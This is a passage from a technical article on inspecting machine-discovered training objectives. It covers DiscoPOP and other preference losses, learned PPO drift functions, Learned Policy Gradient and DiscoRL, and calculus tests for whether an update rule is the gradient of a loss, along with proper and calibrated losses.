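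Hugging Face still offers DiscoPOP in its trainer. The trainer has a separate setting for $\tau$, which suggests that it uses the corrected formula, and leaves it at 0.05 by default. But its default for $\beta$ is 0.1, twice the value used to score GPT-4's candidates.

### The failures at low and high β

Lu and colleagues tried nine values of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 5, on a task in which GPT-2, a small older model, learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored the results. At $\beta=0.01$, training with DiscoPOP got stuck on a model that wrote mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15. The runs that converged ended with rewards of roughly 0.86 or above. Lu and colleagues suspect that the local minimum on the left of the loss curve caused the failure.

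The algebra supports them. The valley always lies at $x=-0.119$, which corresponds to $\rho=-0.119/\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.01 moves it from $\rho=-2.4$ to $-11.9$. For a pair in the valley, the odds are then shifted towards the rejected response by a factor of about 140,000, instead of 11. The valley hardly matters at $\beta=0.05$, but at 0.01 a model that has learned the opposite of the preference can stay in it.

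At $\beta$ of 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked. After that, it was zero and the model's outputs were NaN, the value computers use for an undefined result. Lu and colleagues suggest that a large gradient on the hump caused this and that gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, might help. This explanation is doubtful because DiscoPOP's slope per unit of $\rho$ never exceeds $\beta$ in size, and DPO's slope comes just as close to $\beta$ on badly ordered pairs.

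Rounding could explain the failure better, although nobody seems to have checked. In single-precision arithmetic, $e^{-x}$ is too large to store once $x$ falls below about −88.7, and the computer replaces it with infinity. By then $w$ has rounded to zero. If the corrected code multiplies the two, as GPT-4's code does, the product is undefined, and so is the gradient, which clipping can't repair. At $\beta=0.05$ this would happen only if the margin fell below about −1,770, but the threshold is about −35 at $\beta=2.5$ and −18 at $\beta=5$. Programmers could avoid the problem by computing $w\,e^{-x}$ as the equivalent $\exp\!\big(-x-\log(1+e^{-x/\tau})\big)$, using a standard routine for the logarithm that doesn't overflow.

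### Why training can still work at β = 0.05

Models trained with DiscoPOP at $\beta=0.05$ did slightly better than DPO on the search's own benchmark, so most of them can't have stayed in the valley. Lu and colleagues suggest that the reversed slope might act as a curriculum, an ordering of easier and harder examples, or add useful randomness, but they didn't test either idea.

A more ordinary explanation, also a conjecture, is that pairs don't stay together at zero. All pairs share the same weights, and each update moves some margins more than others. Once the margins are spread out, most pairs lie outside the hump, where DiscoPOP pushes towards the chosen response as DPO does. For margins spread evenly between $-a$ and $a$ (in units of $x$), the average slope is

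$$\frac{f(a)-f(-a)}{2a}$$

which turns negative when $a$ exceeds about 0.21. At $\beta=0.05$, that means margins between about −4.2 and 4.2. Since $\rho$ adds up differences over every token of both responses, two answers of 200 tokens each reach this with an average change of about 0.01 per token. At $\beta=0.01$, the margins would have to spread to about ±21, and the film reviews had at most 60 new tokens. This fits with the run that got stuck, but doesn't prove the explanation.

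The conjecture is easy to test because Hugging Face's trainer records the average of $\beta\rho$ during training. If the conjecture is right, the average should dip below zero before it rises. A second test would be to raise $\tau$ above about 0.11, which keeps both curves in the blend but makes the weight switch slowly enough that the slope is negative everywhere. If models trained at $\tau=0.12$ did as well as those trained at 0.05, the hump would not be the reason for DiscoPOP's scores.

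PADLL, another of GPT-4's losses, is the DPO loss multiplied by 0.9, or by 0.45 when $\rho$ is negative. Its value jumps from 0.31 to 0.62 as $\rho$ crosses zero from below, a break that looks worse on a plot than DiscoPOP's hump. The jump doesn't affect gradient descent, which uses only the slope, and the slope is negative on both sides. Lu and colleagues found that PADLL also did consistently well. Near zero, both losses push harder on pairs the model already orders correctly than on pairs it orders wrongly, and this shared feature might matter more than the hump.

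Lu and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the hump is useful. After training on film reviews, 1.35% of pairs lay between the two turning points, and the chosen and rejected reviews in these pairs were much closer in sentiment (an average gap of 0.98, against 3.90 for all other pairs). They take this as a sign that the hump picks out pairs with unreliable labels. But their breakdown of the other pairs contains an error. It gives an average gap of 4.09 for the 6% of pairs left of the valley and 1.14 for the 92% right of the hump, which can't produce the overall average of 3.86. Swapping the two figures produces it exactly. With the figures swapped, the pairs left of the valley are also near-ties, so the simpler explanation is that models tend to get near-ties wrong, whatever the loss.

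In the main experiment, DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy of four plotted losses at ordering held-out pairs, even though its model scored well on MT-Bench. This suggests that some pairs do remain in the wrong order. Later work has used DiscoPOP for comparison without examining its slope. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* searches over a different part of the preference loss and suggests that its result and DiscoPOP's could be combined.

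### How a hand-written loss can lower the chosen response

A loss that has a derivation can still behave unexpectedly. DPO depends only on $\rho$, a difference that can grow while both of its terms fall. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 3 and that of the rejected response falls by 8, $\rho$ rises by 5. The loss is the same as if the chosen response had gained 3 and the rejected one had lost 2. In the first case, the lost probability has gone to other responses that nobody compared. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the chosen response's probability.

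It can happen even though DPO's slope favours the chosen response, because the two responses share the model's weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to those weights. A small DPO step moves the weights along $g_w-g_l$, so, up to a common positive factor,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\approx\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\approx g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

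$$\Delta\rho\approx\|g_w-g_l\|^2$$

The last line is never negative, so the margin rises as intended. But the first line is negative whenever the overlap $g_w\!\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. With $\|g_w\|^2=1$, $g_w\!\cdot g_l=2$ and $\|g_l\|^2=9$, the chosen response loses 1 unit, the rejected response loses 7, and the margin gains 6. Overlap is likely to be high when the two responses share most of their words. According to Hugging Face's manual, DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing the rejected response rather than raising the chosen one.

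*Rethinking DPO* (2025) examines two remedies by their gradients for the rejected response. The first adds ordinary cross-entropy on the chosen response. This raises the chosen response directly, but since the added term doesn't involve the rejected response, the push against that response is unchanged. The second, DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response falls below its reference probability:

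$$\Delta_{\text{DPOP}}=\beta\Big(\rho-\lambda\max\Big(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}\Big)\Big)$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta_{\text{DPOP}})$. While the penalty is active, the push on the chosen response is $1+\lambda$ times the push on the rejected one. The chosen response then falls only if the overlap exceeds $(1+\lambda)\|g_w\|^2$.

DPOP strengthens the push against the rejected response while the penalty is active, and never softens it. In the example above, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the penalty lowers $\Delta$ from 0.5 to 0.2. This raises the push on the rejected response from $0.38\beta$ to $0.45\beta$, and the push on the chosen one from $0.38\beta$ to $0.90\beta$.

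The functions GPT-4 wrote received all four log-probabilities separately, so the search could have produced a term like DPOP's penalty. DiscoPOP combines them into $\rho$ in its first lines, so it is open to the same displacement as DPO. An engineer who trains on either loss should log the chosen response's probability as well as the margin.

### Preference losses for route planning

A later search, *AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tried to reject bad preference losses before training. It had a language model write preference objectives for networks that plan routes and schedules. In the travelling-salesman problem, for example, the network proposes many tours of the same cities, and the shorter of any two is the chosen tour. The search first looked for a loss on single pairs, then fixed that loss and looked for a rule to weight the pairs. It scored each candidate on both an untrained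 network and a partly trained one, so that a loss couldn't do well only by speeding up early training.

The objective it found for the travelling salesman uses the log-probability margin $d$ between the shorter and the longer tour and their difference in length $g$:

$$z=\alpha d\left(1-b\,\frac{g}{1+g}\right),\qquad s=\log(1+e^{-z}),\qquad \omega=\frac{g}{m}\cdot\frac{|d|}{v}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $b$ are constants, with $b$ between 0 and 1. The variable $m$ measures the spread of tour lengths in the sample, and $v$ measures the spread of log-probabilities. The code limits both $z$ and $\omega$ to fixed ranges. The total loss is the average of $s$ weighted by $\omega$.

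Within its limits, $s$ always slopes downwards in $d$, so it favours the shorter tour from the start. Outside them the slope is zero, and if the limit on $z$ is tight, the most badly misordered pairs receive no correction. A larger difference in length makes $s$ flatter but raises the weight. BOPO, a hand-written alternative, instead makes the curve inside the loss steeper for larger differences. On tours of 100 cities, the network trained with the discovered objective produced tours that were on average 0.088% longer than the shortest possible, compared with 0.174% for the better of two hand-written preference losses.

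The weight $\omega$ needs the same inspection as $w$ in DiscoPOP because it also depends on the margin. Gu and colleagues' formula doesn't show whether training differentiates through $\omega$ or treats it as a constant. If training differentiates through $\omega$, it can reduce the total loss by lowering the weight of a pair with above-average loss. Suppose the average loss is 0.4 and a correctly ordered pair has $z=0.2$, which gives it a loss of 0.60. Widening the margin lowers that loss but also raises the pair's weight, and the second effect on the total is about twice as large. Training would then narrow a margin that it should widen. Treating $\omega$ as a constant removes the problem.

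Before any training, each candidate had to pass four groups of checks. It had to run quickly and return finite gradients, respond correctly when the two solutions were swapped, give nearly the same loss when the costs were rescaled, and, for weighting rules, differ enough from equal weights.

The second check is meant to ensure that the loss favours the preferred solution. As described, it requires the gradients to change sign when the preferred and less preferred solutions are swapped, which isn't enough. The loss $\log(1+e^{x})$ favours the worse solution for every pair, yet it passes because its gradients also change sign. DiscoPOP passes at $x=0$ for the same reason, and fails only if a test pair has an absolute margin between 0.072 and 0.119. A better check would compute the slope at zero and at a range of margins on both sides, and require it to be negative at each. This takes a fraction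 of a second and would reject DiscoPOP at zero.

The rescaling check also seems looser than it sounds. The term $g/(1+g)$ depends on the units of length, so with $b=0.5$, multiplying every length by ten can change the factor on the margin from 0.95 to 0.75. The discovered loss could pass only if the tolerance was generous, the test pairs had small margins, or the program normalised the lengths beforehand.

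## Inspecting an objective stored in a neural network

When a search stores its objective in a neural network, an engineer has no short formula to differentiate by hand, but a program can still compute the objective's slope at any input. The engineer can plot that slope if it depends on two quantities, but not if it depends on a thousand. Some of these networks don't output a loss.

### PPO's clipped objective

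The easier case starts from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. PPO uses the advantage of an action, written $A$, which is the expected return after that action minus the policy's average return from the same state. If a robot's expected return is 10 from its current position and 12 after stepping left, stepping left has an advantage of 2.

PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, then takes many gradient steps on that batch. The probability ratio $r=\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$ measures how far the new policy has moved on each action. PPO maximises the average of

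$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r)\,A\big)$$

where $\text{clip}(r)$ keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Because PPO maximises this objective, a positive slope raises the action's probability, which is the opposite of the rule for a loss.

Without clipping, the slope with respect to $r$ would always be $A$. Clipping sets it to zero once the ratio has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. With $\epsilon=0.2$, once the probability of a good action has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, the action's own term stops pushing it higher. This limits the size of each policy update, because large updates make training unstable.

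The same objective can be written as $rA-f(r,A)$, where

$$f_{\text{PPO}}(r,A)=\max\big(0,\ [r-\text{clip}(r)]\,A\big)$$

This $f$ is PPO's drift function, a penalty on how far the new policy moves from the old one.

### Reading a learned penalty from a heat map

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) kept the term $rA$ and searched for a better penalty. Their penalty, $f$, is a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and eight inputs, all computed from $r$ and $A$, such as $1-r$ and $A\log r$. They left out other information, such as the progress of training, partly because it would have made the network harder to analyse.

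Two design choices make the penalty zero and flat at $r=1$, which a convergence theorem for drift functions requires. First, all eight inputs are zero at that point and the network has no constant terms, so its output is zero. Second, a final step subtracts one millionth and replaces negative results with zero, so the penalty is also flat there. Lu and colleagues also added PPO's penalty to the network's output, so the search began close to PPO. If PPO's penalty had been the best possible, the search could have left the network's contribution at zero.

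The meta-objective was the final return of Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator Brax. Lu and colleagues used evolution strategies to try 32 candidates in each of 672 generations, or about 21,500 training runs of 30 million steps each. The search took two days on four GPUs. They call the resulting algorithm Learnt Policy Optimisation.

To read it, they drew a heat map of the slope of the whole objective, with the ratio on one axis and the advantage on the other. The program rescales advantages within each batch, so an advantage of −1 means one standard deviation below the batch's average. They found two main differences from PPO.

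For bad actions ($A<0$), the slope of the learned objective turns positive once the ratio falls below roughly $1-\epsilon$. PPO stops lowering the action's probability there, whereas the learned objective raises it again. Lu and colleagues call this rollback, a term from an earlier hand-written variant of PPO. Rollback keeps the agent from abandoning an action that has looked poor in one batch.

For good actions ($A>0$), the learned objective still gives the agent an incentive to increase the ratio beyond $1+\epsilon$, where PPO would stop, but the incentive weakens as the ratio grows. It fades soonest for the largest advantages, which may be errors in the agent's own estimates. Lu and colleagues call this cautious optimism.

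Both features spread probability more evenly over the actions, so the agent explores more. Designers often encourage exploration by adding a separate bonus based on the policy's entropy. In ten training runs on Ant, the learned objective kept entropy well above PPO's without such a bonus. An engineer who checked the objective only for an entropy term would have missed this effect.

The map also showed sharp spikes near $r=1$, in the regions where the policy has moved against the advantage. Lu and colleagues had two reasons to think these were artefacts of the network's design. The spikes were missing from a second network that had started from scratch instead of from PPO, and adding them to a hand-written copy of the objective didn't improve results. The second network is weak evidence, though, because it performed much worse despite a search on 350 specialised processors.

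A heat map shows the objective only within the plotted range. If training on a new task produces more extreme ratios or advantages, the engineer has to extend the plot.

### Writing the network as a formula

Lu and colleagues then wrote a penalty by hand that reproduces the two main features:

$$f(r,A)=\begin{cases}\max\big(0,\ (r-1)A-2\tanh\frac{(r-1)A}{2}\big) & A\ge 0\\[4pt] \max\big(0,\ A\log r-0.6\tanh\frac{A\log r}{0.6}\big) & A<0\end{cases}$$

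They named the algorithm Discovered Policy Optimisation. It has no connection with direct preference optimisation, although the initials are the same.

Differentiating $rA-f$ shows how each case works. For a good action with $r>1$, the slope is

$$\frac{A}{\cosh^2\big((r-1)A/2\big)}$$

which shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. For a bad action with $r<1$, it is

$$A\left[1-\frac1r\tanh^2\left(\frac{A\log r}{0.6}\right)\right]$$

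which turns positive when the term being subtracted exceeds 1. Everywhere else the slope is $A$. The table compares it with PPO's slope at $\epsilon=0.2$.

| Ratio $r$ | PPO, $A=1$ | Discovered Policy Optimisation, $A=1$ | PPO, $A=-1$ | Discovered Policy Optimisation, $A=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2.10 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +0.34 |
| 0.7 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −0.59 |
| 1.0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
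| 1.5 | 0 | +0.94 | −1 | −1 |
| 2.0 | 0 | +0.79 | −1 | −1 |

At $r=2$, the slope is only 0.54 for an action with an advantage of 3, compared with 0.79 for an action with an advantage of 1. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern in the network, with a smaller slope for extreme advantages.

The ratio at which the formula's rollback starts varies with the advantage. It is about 0.41 for an advantage of −0.5, 0.56 for −1 and 0.70 for −2, whereas Lu and colleagues describe the network's rollback as starting at roughly $1-\epsilon$. The formula's push back also grows without limit as the ratio approaches zero, reaching about +9 at $r=0.1$ for an advantage of −1, so an engineer who adopts the formula should watch for very small ratios.

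All these objectives agree at $r=1$, where every batch begins, so the first gradient step on a batch is the same as PPO's and only later steps can differ. In the Ant runs, the program took 128 steps per batch (four passes over 32 portions), so 127 of them could differ. A user who took only one step per batch would get no benefit.

Averaged over ten runs per task, both the network and the formula beat PPO on most Brax tasks. The search had trained only on Ant, and Lu and colleagues kept the settings that Brax's developers had chosen for PPO. The formula matched the network, so the distillation seems to have kept the parts of the objective that matter, although a small drop in performance would be hard to see because the paper gives only learning curves, without final scores. The formula's advantage over the network is that anyone can add it to an existing PPO program in a few lines and check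 its slope by hand.

Lu and colleagues warn that both the network and the formula could be fitted to details of Brax's PPO implementation, which prioritises speed over data efficiency.

### Objectives that change during training

In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the drift network one more input, the fraction of training the agent has completed. The objective now depends on three quantities, which a single heat map can't show, so they drew three heat maps, for the start, middle and end of training.

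At the start, the map resembles that of Learnt Policy Optimisation, with rollback for bad actions and no clipping for good ones. By the end, this pattern has reversed, so an engineer who looked only at the first map would misjudge the objective's final behaviour. The objective now pulls back good actions whose probability has risen a long way, and keeps pushing bad actions down without limit. The average slope also changes from positive to negative, which Jackson and colleagues interpret as a shift from encouraging varied behaviour to discouraging it.

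The researchers ran the search on one game, a simplified Space Invaders, and tested the result on other simplified games and on Brax. The time-dependent objective outperformed both PPO and the version without time dependence, though it often passed PPO only towards the end of training. Each result comes from three runs. The listed settings also differ in one value, apparently the cap on gradient size, which is 8.0 for the learned objective and 0.5 for PPO. This difference might explain part of the gain over PPO.

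The user of such an objective must decide in advance how long to train. Stopping halfway produces a model trained almost entirely on the optimistic part of the schedule, while continuing past the planned end gives the network an input above 1, which never occurred during the search.

### Learned Policy Gradient

Drift networks output a number that goes into an objective. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) instead searched for an update rule whose outputs directly determine the changes to the agent. They wanted to know whether a search could find a replacement for value estimates.

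Temporal-difference learning is a common way to learn such estimates. After each step, it moves the estimate for the current state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This is an example of bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to improve another.

Under Learned Policy Gradient, the agent outputs a policy and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers, to which Oh and colleagues assigned no meaning. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, then works backwards through 20 steps of experience. At each step it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's vectors for the current and next states. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$. The agent's weights change in the direction

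$$\Delta\theta\propto\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\alpha_y\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\big]$$

A positive $\hat\pi$ makes the chosen action more likely. The second term moves the agent's vector towards its target, and the constant $\alpha_y$ sets how strongly. The recurrent network never receives the agent's observations or the identity of its actions, so the same rule can train agents in very different environments. For example, a rule found by searching on toy problems can train agents to play Atari games.

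The vector $y$ can help the agent only if the recurrent network both produces useful targets for it and uses it to set $\hat\pi$. This made the search unstable, so Oh and colleagues added penalties for large outputs and overconfident predictions, and adjusted each agent's step size to its environment. Removing any one of these measures tended to make training very unstable.

To find out what $y$ had come to represent, they fixed the policy in a small grid world and let only $y$ change. In some of its entries, large values appeared near rewards and then spread to neighbouring squares, as value estimates do. They also trained a small network to recover the true values from $y$ and tested it on ten new grid worlds, where it was almost as accurate as temporal-difference learning at the discount factor in use, 0.995. The network could also recover values for discount factors as low as 0.9, which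 give much less weight to distant rewards. The single number that temporal-difference learning keeps for each state doesn't contain enough information to do that.

Oh and colleagues optimised the rule by differentiating through a short window of updates. When Jackson and colleagues gave the rule information about time, this method failed to produce a schedule that adapted to the length of training, while evolution strategies succeeded. A rule may therefore ignore an input because of the search method, even if the input is useful.

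### DiscoRL

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2025 *Nature* article from Google DeepMind, presents a larger successor. Its project page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes an agent that makes two kinds of predictions. Some have a fixed meaning, such as the value of an action, while the search determines the meaning of the rest.

A second network, called the meta-network, generates the training signal. It takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as inputs, and outputs target action probabilities and target predictions (Gaspard, 2026, *GREMLIN*). Each update moves the agent's outputs towards these targets. Some of the predictions have no fixed meaning, and in Gaspard's agents these form a vector of 600 numbers.

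The meta-network starts with random weights, so the agents' first updates are random too. Many agents then train in parallel, each in its own environment but all with the same meta-network. The program estimates how well the updated agents perform and differentiates back through their updates to improve the meta-network. Gaspard reports that each agent trained for 20 to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. The final search used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours. Once the search ends, the meta-network's weights stay fixed and new agents train with it from scratch.

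Oh and colleagues produced two versions of the DiscoRL rule, Disco57 and Disco103. They searched for Disco57 on 57 Atari games, then tried it unchanged on ProcGen's procedurally generated games and DMLab-30's three-dimensional tasks. For Disco103, they added both collections to the search. They tested both versions on three further environments: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that performance rose with the number and variety of environments in the search. The Atari games were the search's training set, so the results on new environments are better evidence that the rule is general.

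Gaspard got less favourable results when he compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-written method that learns action values with a neural network, on six tasks with five agents per method. DQN had the higher average on four tasks and Disco103 on two. On Breakout, DQN scored 9.18 and Disco103 scored 1.55, hardly better than the 1.42 of agents trained with a meta-network that still had its random starting weights. But his agents were small, saw the game's memory instead of its screen, and trained for only 4 million decisions, so the comparison doesn't contradict the published results. It suggests the rule's advantage may depend on how people use it.

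Oh and colleagues found that the predictions without a fixed meaning came to identify events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's behaviour will be. This gives an engineer some idea of what information is available to the meta-network, but doesn't show how the meta-network uses it. For example, it doesn't show whether the meta-network would raise or lower the probability of an action because a large reward was coming.

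### When an update rule has a loss

Oh and colleagues describe the meta-network as defining a loss function, which is correct for a single update. The targets are constant during that update, and the agent takes a gradient step that brings its outputs closer to them. The meta-network then produces new targets, so the next step lowers a different function. To plot the objective, an engineer needs one function $L(\theta)$ whose gradient gives every update.

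Calculus provides a test for whether such a function exists. Let $u(\theta)$ be the update that the rule makes when the agent has weights $\theta$. Its Jacobian is the table of numbers

$$J_{ij}=\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial\theta_j}$$

which shows how the update to weight $i$ changes when weight $j$ changes. If $u=-\nabla L$, then $J_{ij}=-\partial^2L/\partial\theta_i\partial\theta_j$. The order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function, so $J_{ij}=J_{ji}$ and the Jacobian is symmetric. The converse also holds: if $u$ is smooth and its Jacobian is symmetric at every setting of the weights, there is a loss whose gradient gives the updates.

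The simplest failure has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the update $u=(b,-a)$. Its Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two off-diagonal numbers differ, so no loss function produces these updates. With very small steps, the weights circle the origin and return to where they began. A loss that fell all the way round would have to be lower at the end than at the start, which is impossible because the weights are the same at both points. With a step size of 0.1, the weights spiral outwards instead, and after one turn they are about 37% further from the origin.

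Ordinary temporal-difference learning fails the test too. Suppose every episode passes through state 1, which gives no reward, and then state 2, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the updates to the two value estimates are proportional to

$$u_1=0.9V_2-V_1,\qquad u_2=1-V_2$$

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0.9\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The estimate for state 1 depends on the estimate for state 2, but not the other way round. If the program instead followed the gradient of the total squared error, it would also change $V_2$ to agree with $V_1$, which would spread errors from earlier states to later ones. Temporal-difference learning avoids this by treating the target as a constant, and it still settles on the correct values here, $V_2=1$ and $V_1=0.9$.

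An update rule may still be a good one even if it isn't the gradient of any loss. Some such rules lower a simple quantity at every step. For example, the update $(-a+b,\,-a-b)$ to weights $a$ and $b$ has an asymmetric Jacobian, so it can't be the gradient of a loss, but with small steps $a^2+b^2$ falls steadily as both weights approach zero. An engineer who finds such a quantity can monitor it during training, although its gradient doesn't give the updates.

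For a large agent, the full Jacobian $J$ would be too big to store, but the engineer can choose two random directions $v$ and $w$ in weight space and compare $w\cdot Jv$ with $v\cdot Jw$, which automatic differentiation can compute without building $J$. The calculation must include how the targets change with the agent's weights. Any difference larger than rounding error rules out a loss, but agreement at a few points doesn't prove that one exists.

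Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, write the update of a rule like Disco103 as a function of the agent's weights, its latest experience, and an internal state carried over from earlier updates. The engineer must also hold the experience and internal state fixed, so that the update depends only on the weights. Both Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL will probably fail the test, because the targets for one state can depend on predictions for another, as in temporal-difference learning.

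### Inspecting a rule that has no loss

Learned Policy Gradient takes 64 numbers at each of 20 steps, or 1,280 in all. Even if each number could have only two values, no computer could try every combination, so an engineer has to choose which situations to examine.

An engineer can check the direction of the update in situations where the right answer is obvious. For example, the engineer could write a short episode in which an action earns a reward of 1, run the rule on it, and confirm that the action becomes more likely. Further checks could change the reward to −1 or delay it by several steps. With DiscoRL, the engineer would compare the target probability of the action with its current probability. These checks resemble testing a preference loss at several margins, but they cover far less of the input space. The agent's predictions are also inputs to the rule, so the engineer would need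 to repeat each check with predictions from different stages of training.

An engineer can also look for the rule's fixed points, the settings at which it stops changing the agent. Oh et al. (2020) noted that nothing in their method prevented predictions from cycling or diverging. They fixed a policy, started two copies of the predictions from different random values, and updated both with the rule. The two copies became almost identical when averaged over 128 grid worlds. This is good evidence that the predictions have a stable meaning in small environments with a fixed policy. The policy also changes in real training, so an engineer should also start an agent at a known best policy in a small environment and check whether the rule leaves that policy unchanged.

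The eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which describe how it stretches or rotates certain directions, help with this check. Near a fixed point, small disturbances die away if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts and the steps are small enough. In the temporal-difference example both eigenvalues are −1, so errors shrink. For $(b,-a)$ they are $i$ and $-i$, with real parts of zero, so the weights circle without settling.

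Removing inputs shows which ones matter. Oh and colleagues tested a version of Learned Policy Gradient in which temporal-difference learning supplied ordinary value estimates and the search found only the policy update. It did much worse on the training environments than the full version, so letting the search choose what to predict improved performance. This test required a new search. Replacing an input to a finished rule with a constant takes less computation, but a drop in performance is then harder to interpret. The rule may depend on the information in that input, or it may fail because it never received that constant during the search.

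Luo and Li studied the finished Disco103 from the outside, in tasks where two or more agents learn together. They briefly disturbed one agent's behaviour and measured how the disturbance fed back through its learning partner. The disturbance died away faster under Disco103 than under a multi-agent version of PPO. They also report that the predictions without a fixed meaning became almost uniform, which suggests that they carried little information in these tasks. The entropy they give for these predictions, 8.485 nats, needs checking because the maximum for 600 categories is $\log 600$, or about 6.4 nats. The figure would be possible in bits, where the maximum is about 9.2. Google DeepMind has released Disco103's weights and code, so other researchers can repeat the measurement.

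## What can be proved about an objective before training

Running an update rule on chosen inputs can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. A proof can rule out a fault because it covers every input, but it establishes only one property, and its conclusion holds only if its assumptions are true.

Before training, an engineer can prove that an objective has a given property by checking the finished objective against a mathematical condition, such as the condition on TaylorGLO's coefficients that gives the right slope at the start of training. The engineer can instead restrict the search to objectives that have the property, so that the result needs no separate check. This restriction excludes every other objective, including some that might train better models.

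### Proper losses

Suppose an event has true probability $\eta$ and a model reports $q$. Write $\ell_1(q)$ for the loss when the event happens and $\ell_0(q)$ for the loss when it doesn't. The loss is proper if, for every $\eta$, the expected loss $\eta\,\ell_1(q)+(1-\eta)\,\ell_0(q)$ is lowest at $q=\eta$. For smooth losses, the test is whether two expressions agree at every $q$:

$$-\frac{\ell_1'(q)}{1-q}=\frac{\ell_0'(q)}{q}=w(q),\qquad w(q)>0$$

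If they do, the slope of the expected loss is $w(q)(q-\eta)$, which is negative below the true probability and positive above it.

A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. Let $\ell_1(q)$ and $\ell_0(q)$ be the losses for reporting probability $q$ when the event does and does not happen. A differentiable two-class loss is proper if $-\ell_1'(q)/(1-q)$ and $\ell_0'(q)/q$ are equal and positive for every $q$ between 0 and 1. Both expressions equal $1/(q(1-q))$ for cross-entropy and 2 for squared error, so both losses are proper. For absolute error they are $1/(1-q)$ and $1/q$, which differ, so it is not proper. If the true probability is 70%, expected absolute error is lowest when the model reports 100%. Baikal is not proper either, because its expected value in the same case is lowest at about 57%.

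Properness guarantees correct probabilities only at the minimum of the true expected loss. Training lowers the average loss on a finite set of examples, and that set usually contains each photograph once, with one label. A network large enough to memorise the set gets the lowest cross-entropy by assigning a probability near 1 to every example's label, whatever the true probabilities are, so it can be overconfident even though its loss is proper.

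### Searching only among proper losses

A simple construction produces proper losses without any testing. Let the model output a score $z$, and choose a smooth, rising curve $g$ that turns scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. Let $G$ be a function whose slope is $g$, and define the loss for a label $y$ of 0 or 1 as

$$L(z,y)=G(z)-yz$$

The loss has slope $g(z)-y$ with respect to the score $z$, so the expected loss has slope $g(z)-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the true probability. The expected slope is zero exactly where the reported probability $g(z)$ equals $\eta$. Choosing $g(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ gives cross-entropy, and any other rising curve gives another proper loss. The slope of the loss always lies between −1 and 1, so one mislabelled example can't dominate training as it can with Baikal.

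Three methods search over such curves. In *Supervised Learning: No Loss No Cry*, Nock and Menon (2020) learn the curve together with the classifier. In *All Your Loss Are Belong to Bayes*, Walder and Nock (2020) build it by integrating the square of a random function. Because a square is never negative, the curve never falls. *LegendreTron* (2023) extends the idea to many classes by making $G$ a convex function of all the scores and using its gradient as the list of probabilities.

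The guarantee applies only when the loss and the curve are used together. If an engineer trains with a learned $g$ but converts the scores to probabilities with the usual softmax, the probabilities will be wrong.

None of these methods could have found Baikal, label smoothing or the evolved loss that resembles label smoothing, because all three reach their minimum at a predicted probability below 1 even when the label is certain. Label smoothing seems to account for part of the improvement from learned classification losses. A search restricted to proper losses misses that part, although the engineer can add smoothing by hand afterwards.

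### Calibrated losses

Many applications need only the right answer and can do without an accurate probability. Let $a$ be a score whose sign is the model's answer, and let $\phi(a)$ be the loss when the true answer is yes and $\phi(-a)$ the loss when it is no. If yes is right with probability $\eta$, the expected loss is

$$H(\eta,a)=\eta\,\phi(a)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-a)$$

The standard definition of calibration comes from Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. As *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) explains it, forcing the score to have the wrong sign must lead to a strictly larger expected loss whenever $\eta\neq\tfrac12$:

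$$\min_{a\ \text{of the wrong sign, or }0}H(\eta,a)\;>\;\min_{\text{all }a}H(\eta,a)$$

The engineer can check whether a convex loss, one that never bends downwards, is calibrated without computing these minima. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) states that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when its slope at zero exists and is negative. This is because the expected loss at $a=0$ has slope $(2\eta-1)\phi'(0)$, which is negative when yes is the more likely answer. A convex curve that is falling at zero has its minimum to the right of zero, where the answer is yes.

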